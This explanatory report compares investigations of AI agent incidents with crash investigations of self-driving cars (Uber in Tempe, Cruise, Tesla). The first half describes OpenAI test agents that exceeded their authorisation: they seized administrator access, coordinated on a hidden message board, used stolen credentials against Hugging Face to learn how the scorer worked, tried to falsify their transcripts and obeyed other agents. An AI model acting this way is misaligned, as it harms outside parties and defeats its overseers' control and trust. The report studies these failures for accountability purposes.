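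The timing of the copy is a more serious problem. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but according to its Black Hat talk, agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that ran Artifactory by 19 July. With those rights, they could probably delete or change messages. The investigators think this is unlikely to have affected the copy, because they saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and the agents had little reason to delete them. But the investigators had no transcripts from the days after 13 July, when the agents had the most power to tamper with the board.

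It would help to compare in the other direction too, checking whether the copy still contains the messages that agents posted according to their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues do not report such a test. Their second list of messages, built from the transcripts, had about 110,000 entries, compared with roughly 70,000 messages and files in the copy. They attribute the surplus to duplicates and, more often, to posts that had failed, for instance because they were too long, but deleted messages would also produce a surplus.

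Earlier evidence was lost on 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory. Agents had gained administrator rights over the previous copy on 26 June and were also leaving each other messages there. OpenAI investigated after heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage on 4 July. The switch removed the agents' access but also erased their earlier messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, and had to rely on OpenAI's statement that nothing critical happened between the two.

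### What the agents were looking for

The first accounts gave the same simple motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal ExploitGym's solutions, which it expected Hugging Face to host. In July, Fortune (2026) described the models as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

The outside investigators, who had the transcripts, came to a different view. Within hours of founding the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. They could produce the right flag for any task, so they had little need to steal one. But they thought a scorer would read their transcripts, and they had no way to satisfy it. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked.

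They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not turned on any transcript checks, so an agent could apparently have passed just by submitting the flag it had worked out.

The investigators measured motives by having a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
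| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two figures are too close to show which motive was the main one. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other attempts for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they note that an agent might want records of other attempts for either reason.

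That the agents already had the flags is better evidence than the table. An agent looking for solutions and one trying to understand the scorer would both download private datasets from Hugging Face, so the company could hardly tell the two apart from its logs. Its inference was sensible given that evidence. The transcripts also show that the solutions, the most obvious target, were of little use to the agents by then.

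It is less clear where the idea of searching Hugging Face came from. On 9 July the board's founder noticed a restricted dataset there containing runs from a similar test, thought it might include something useful, and asked whether anyone had credentials. Another leading agent hoped Hugging Face's computers were hosting the ExploitGym target programs, but apparently lost interest when others found no sign of this.

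In the transcripts, agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This contradicts Fortune's suggestion that the models might not have thought of their work as cheating.

A replay could test the explanation about the scorer. Investigators would give the agents the same tasks, truthfully tell half of the agents that nobody will check how they got the flag, and count how many still attack. If the explanation is right, the attacks should largely disappear among the agents told this. Nobody could run this test on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

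### Acting on another agent's message

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had first read messages urging or inviting them to do so. This complicates the question of whether the attack was their own decision. A decision is a system's own only if its inputs were ones the operator and user meant it to have, and OpenAI did not mean its agents to read each other's messages. By that standard, an agent that joined the attack because of a message was following foreign instructions, much as in a prompt injection.

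The comparison is only partly right. In a prompt injection, an outsider uses the agent for their own purposes. Here the instructions came from other copies of the same two models, which had similar tasks and the same goal. The agent that set up the board had no such messages to follow at the time. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same store, and asked them for help.

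Agents could also refuse after reading the messages. One read about the attack, judged it malicious and stayed out. Another asked the board for permission to use a hacked account to email a dataset's owner. The agent that had found the credentials vetoed the plan as social engineering (deceiving people to gain access), and the agent that had asked complied. These cases were rare. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

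Some of the agents seem to have treated messages as orders. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received tasks that traced back to a single coordinating agent. When others pressed one agent to run an experiment that would ruin its own chances, it reasoned, "We should obey collective." An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained the agents to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. If that training explains the obedience, the agents carried a learned behaviour into a setting where nobody wanted it. The investigators could not pursue this because it was outside their scope.

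OpenAI selected nearly all the transcripts by searching for the board's address, so the dataset doesn't show how many agents attacked Hugging Face without ever seeing the board. Without those agents for comparison, the 90 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how much of the attack the messages caused.

The but-for test doesn't single out any one agent either. Hundreds of agents were trying to get further into Hugging Face's systems, and if the first to succeed had stopped, another might well have succeeded a little later. It makes more sense to consider the agents as a group. The investigators identified no outsider behind the attack, and the messages came from OpenAI's own agents. The attack was therefore the behaviour of the system that OpenAI had set running, even if many of the agents would not have attacked on their own.

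### An investigator that had taken part

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. These agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, picked out passages for people to read, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

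About 5 per cent of the attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol itself. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model lied in its analysis, perhaps because reading about agents that helped each other made it more inclined to do the same. They noticed no specific instance of lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

They did notice ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and no one noticed the error for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

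The analysis agents also tended to adopt the view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since the attacking agent had approval from the other agents on the board.

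This bias matters most for findings that something was rare. The investigators report that agents seldom tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks, and that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, though none did. A reader that sees deception as harmless would undercount attempts to deceive people. The investigators did not measure what share of real cases their searches found, and the spoofing they at first missed suggests that this share could be well below 100 per cent.

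Other findings are less open to error. The message counts came from matching simple text patterns, OpenAI's exact times supported the timestamps, and a person can confirm a traced message by checking the tool call that wrote it. The figure of 96 transcripts is more likely too low than too high.

Having a different developer's model analyze at least a sample would have been a useful check. It would not have caught everything, but it would have removed the worry that the model doing the analysis was protecting copies of itself.

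### Objections to the terms

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on the seven questions the investigators could answer. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the test. They left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have behaved worse under other circumstances. The investigation also excluded the unauthorised message boards that the agents had been using in training since May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

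OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the rest appear as paraphrases. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they mark in the text.

Critics objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent, and said other industries would not call it so. In their view, OpenAI could refuse access next time if it disliked the result, and it got credit for outside scrutiny without taking the full risk. The investigators partly anticipated this objection. They write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also took no payment, and OpenAI twice gave them more time and data than it had first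 agreed to.

A more specific objection was that the records could not show how the agents' cooperation began, because it was already under way on 26 June, the first day in scope. One critic thought the investigators should have insisted on earlier data or withdrawn. The investigators replied that root causes were outside the agreed scope.

The report gives a better answer to part of this objection. OpenAI had wiped the earlier board, and the agent that founded the new one discovered on its own that it could leave messages, so the July plan did not need instructions from June. But the objection still holds for the models' readiness to cooperate, which they may have learned during the months of training that nobody outside OpenAI examined.

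### What METR had asked for

METR had published a proposal for such investigations in July, just before its work at OpenAI began. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log every case where an agent seriously violates its users' or developers' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or review an investigation of the worst ones. In a review of four companies, published in May, METR had counted 44 incidents.

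The table compares the access that METR proposed with what the investigators had in August.

| Proposed access | Access in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the model behind about 95 per cent of the attackers |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the incident happened | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for the main board from 7 to 13 July |
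| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None |
| Experiments that leave out parts of the training data | None |

The investigators therefore had good evidence of what the agents did and wrote, but almost none of why the models were disposed to do it. More time with the same transcripts would not have helped, because the missing evidence was in the deactivated model and its training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could come first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

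## Crash investigations of automated vehicles

The Hugging Face investigators could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Road accidents in the United States have a permanent investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency founded in 1967. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes but doesn't assign blame. The law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

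On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software perceived her, in steps as short as a tenth of a second.

### Six seconds in Tempe

The car used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted each object's path from the usual goal of that kind of object and from the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the software had already detected it. The software generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. It assigned no goal to "other" objects, so it assumed they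 would stay where they were.

Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the tracking history and treated the object as new. The table gives the logged sequence.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
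| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but none of these predictions showed her crossing it. When the software kept the same classification for two readings in a row, it could use some tracking history, but it combined that history with the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane, so its prediction was still wrong.

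At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path, and the plan no longer worked.

The car still did not brake hard because the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, which was any situation that required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real. The human operator was supposed to take over in that second, but the car gave her no alert. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision.

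It couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

A rough calculation indicates how much these limits mattered. From the logged speeds, the car was about 22.3 metres from the woman when the emergency began, travelling at 19.3 metres per second. To stop in time, it needed a deceleration of

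v² / (2d) = 19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 metres per second squared

This is above Uber's limit but below the 9 or so that Tempe police calculated the car could achieve on that road. Removing the one-second pause alone would have done little, because Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, and the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later removed the pause and raised the limit on braking build-up to 20 metres per second cubed. On the same assumptions, those changes would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Recognising her path a few seconds earlier would have helped much more.

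### What the log left out

The log recorded what the software did but often not why, so investigators also needed design descriptions, company statements and interviews.

| Finding | What the recordings contained | What investigators learned elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The software predicted the wrong path | Each classification and prediction | Uber's design ignored an object's history after a change of classification |
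| The car did not brake hard | The start and end of the pause | The braking limits, and Uber's explanation that the pause was meant to prevent needless braking after false alarms |
| Volvo's own emergency braking did not act | Nothing, because the system was off | Uber and Volvo said the two sets of radar could interfere, and that the brakes could not rank competing commands |
| The operator reacted too late | Video of her looking down from 6 seconds to 1 second before impact | Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and her supervisor did not report ever reviewing her videos |
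| Uber should have expected people to cross there | Nothing | Operators said that they routinely met jaywalkers |

The NTSB report only partly explains why the software never recognised a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to the absence of a crosswalk, since the design did not consider jaywalkers. But the report also states that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and that its only limitation was that it did not assign them a goal. That explains a wrong prediction but not a wrong classification. Elsewhere the report only calls object identification a challenging task. The log contains the labels, but the report does not explain how the software arrived at them.

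Everything known about the car's perception also came from Uber. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company supplied a summary of the data and, on request, a playback of the sensor recordings. The chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a senior Volvo adviser were members of the investigating group. They understood the systems but worked for companies with a stake in the result.

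The investigators could check part of Uber's data against Volvo's control modules, which had recorded 8 to 15 seconds around the impact. The two sources agreed on the car's movements. Volvo's modules contained nothing about the classifications, so the account of those depends on Uber's records and on how well they match the video and the scene.

Volvo also simulated what might have happened with its standard emergency braking, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, staged the crash with a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model, which either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

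Uber replayed the recorded sensor data through a changed version of its software, from September 2018. It reported that the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The developers already knew about this crash, so the result provides little evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

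The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, which it attributed to her being distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor safety practices, the pedestrian's crossing and weak state oversight as contributing factors. Those conclusions depend on what the operator and the company should have done, which investigators could not have determined from any log of the software.

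### What Cruise knew and what regulators heard

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her too, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the crash. Cruise (2024) then filed the findings with California's utilities regulator.

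Exponent could explain the dragging from the car's data. Just before impact, the collision-detection lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. A camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs the whole time. The car stopped only when the software registered a fault because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others.

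The data were therefore good enough to reconstruct the accident. The failure was in passing the information on, as Quinn Emanuel's timeline for the next day shows.

| Time on 3 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video became available, but no employee received a notification |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer worked out from technical data that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath, and told a chat channel with 77 members |
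| 6:28 a.m. | Staff received a link to the full video |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefed the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. The video kept cutting out, and nobody mentioned the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), again without mentioning it |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sent NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise filed its first written report with NHTSA, which left out the dragging |

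Cruise's staff had planned to play the video without explaining it and wait for questions. NHTSA's rules require a written description of what happened after a crash as well as before it, but the second report, which a paralegal filed on 10 October without a lawyer's review, repeated the first and stated that there were no updates. The third report included the dragging. Even after its senior leaders knew otherwise, Cruise kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately.

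Nobody could establish which video the DMV saw. The DMV maintained that the footage ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled that the presenter played the full version, but one disagreed. A forensic check of his computer confirmed that he had the full video and shared his screen, but did not establish what he played. Quinn Emanuel thought the full video was more likely, though it had not interviewed any regulators. It also said it was indisputable that Cruise had not told the DMV about the dragging.

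Cruise's internal records had similar limits. More than 100 employees had opened the database of photographs from the scene, but it did not record who looked at which ones. According to Fortune (2024), the investigation could not determine what the remote assistance team saw that evening. Notes from an earlier internal interview describe a team member seeing and hearing "the bumps". Quinn Emanuel learned of the interview only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff, and could not question the people involved.

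The law firm found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, though some of its own evidence suggests otherwise. One employee recalled hearing that a colleague had said after the DMV meeting, "we dodged a bullet". This account is second-hand, and being relieved that nobody asked is different from planning to hide something. But Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm's clients included General Motors and that the report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions.

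The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging, as the company acknowledged in its statement on the reviews. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Uber had already sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

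### The missing file in Benavides v. Tesla

In the Cruise case, everyone agreed that the data existed. In Benavides v. Tesla, the two sides disputed what had happened to them.

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, left the road in the Florida Keys and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had dropped his phone and looked away from the road. The trial began in Miami on 14 July 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025).

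The plaintiffs wanted a file called the collision snapshot. Electrek (2025) reports that the car saved video and other sensor data in this file, uploaded it to Tesla within about three minutes of the crash, and then deleted its own copy. Tesla maintained that the data could not be found, but Electrek interprets the trial transcript as evidence of deliberate deception by the company.

Deleting a file usually only marks its space as free. The contents survive until the computer writes over them, which can happen when it is switched on. A hacker known as greentheonly, who had recovered data from damaged Teslas before, therefore warned the plaintiffs' lawyers against simply powering up the unit. According to TechSpot's *Hacker's intervention exposes Tesla crash records, shifts legal precedent*, the lawyers obtained the original hardware from the Florida Highway Patrol and had him work on a forensic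 copy.

According to the Washington Post, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), the hacker was in a Starbucks near Miami airport when he found the data within minutes, still marked for deletion. He also confirmed that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Electrek instead mainly credits Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction specialist whom the plaintiffs had hired to recover the data. The two accounts are compatible if Moore was the expert witness and the hacker helped with the recovery.

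*Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car* (Bolado, 2025) reports that the plaintiffs' reconstruction expert told jurors at the trial that Tesla had deleted the data after the crash. David Shoemaker, who managed Tesla's Autopilot team, said someone or something had likely deleted or moved the data by mistake, but he didn't know how or why. This comes from a news summary on the website of Singleton Schreiber, the plaintiffs' law firm. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame for the crash.

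The deletion in the car is weak evidence of concealment. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, citing the Post, reports that Tesla's units at that time routinely uploaded crash data and then marked the local copy for deletion. The upload record is much stronger evidence, because it shows that Tesla had received the data it later could not produce. It can't show whether the company lost the file through carelessness or withheld it.

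The recovered data showed that the system had detected the people ahead. The car had also detected that it was leaving the drivable area, but it gave no alert and did not brake, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). Without the file, the plaintiffs would have had a harder time arguing that the car detected the danger and failed to act. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla partly responsible, leaving the company facing about $243 million in damages.

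### What crash recorders have to store

A recorder that anyone can read without the manufacturer's help would prevent part of this dispute. US rules for event data recorders, which store a few seconds of data around a crash, date from 2006. They do not require manufacturers to fit a recorder, but a fitted recorder must store signals such as speed, braking and seat belt use, and the manufacturer must make a tool for reading them commercially available. The rules originally covered the five seconds before a crash, and NHTSA adopted a 20-second period in December 2024.

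United Nations Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems, requires a separate data store that records when the system was switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. These entries help establish whether the person or the system was driving. The requirement is more specific than the EU AI Act's logging duty, but the regulation does not apply in the United States.

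Neither set of rules requires the car to keep its camera images, object classifications or predictions. In Tempe, the required signals would have shown the car travelling at about 43 mph without hard braking, but not its classifications changing between vehicle, bicycle and "other", which came from Uber's development logs. Event data recorders also mainly cover the approach to a crash and the impact, so one could have missed most of the dragging in San Francisco, which ended 8.8 seconds after the first contact.

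Reporting rules have changed more since Tempe. Federal guidance in 2018 was voluntary, and the NTSB responded with recommendations for companies that test automated cars, which NHTSA (2020) quotes in its reply. Since 2021, an NHTSA standing order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Cruise filed its incomplete reports under that order, so the duty to report did not ensure that the written account matched the data.

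### Cars compared with language-model agents

Investigators of the Tempe crash could read the rule that kept the brakes off, because engineers had written down the software's four object classes, its fixed limits on braking and its one-second pause. These rules did not explain why the software labelled a woman as a vehicle. Some newer driving software uses one large neural network for more of the steps between camera image and steering, so it may leave fewer readable labels and rules than Uber's did. A language model has no written rule that determines when it will pay an unlisted account, so investigators have to estimate its behaviour from re-runs.

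A car also leaves physical evidence that its manufacturer doesn't control. Hours before anyone at Cruise watched the full video, a contractor at the scene in San Francisco photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the taxi had moved. The payment agent leaves no such evidence, so investigators have to check the firm's version of events against the records of the bank or another outside party.

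A car's signals are also easier to check for gaps than an agent's logs, because speed and position change continuously and a missing or altered stretch tends to conflict with the values around it. An agent can send an email or edit a memory file at any moment, and if the entry for that action is missing, the neighbouring entries may not show it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also tried to falsify their own transcripts, but nothing suggests that the software in these three cars did.

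Language model agents are easier to investigate than cars in one respect, because everything the model receives can be stored exactly, while a car's recordings capture only part of the scene. For example, when NTSB investigators visited the site of the Tempe crash at the hour it had happened, they could see considerably further than the dashcam video suggested.

Recorded inputs can be replayed only until the re-run system acts differently from the original. Uber could feed the recorded sensor data to its new software only until the point where it would have braked. After that, the car would have been in a different place and its sensors would have recorded a different scene, which someone has to simulate. The same problem arises when a re-run of the payment agent makes new tool calls.
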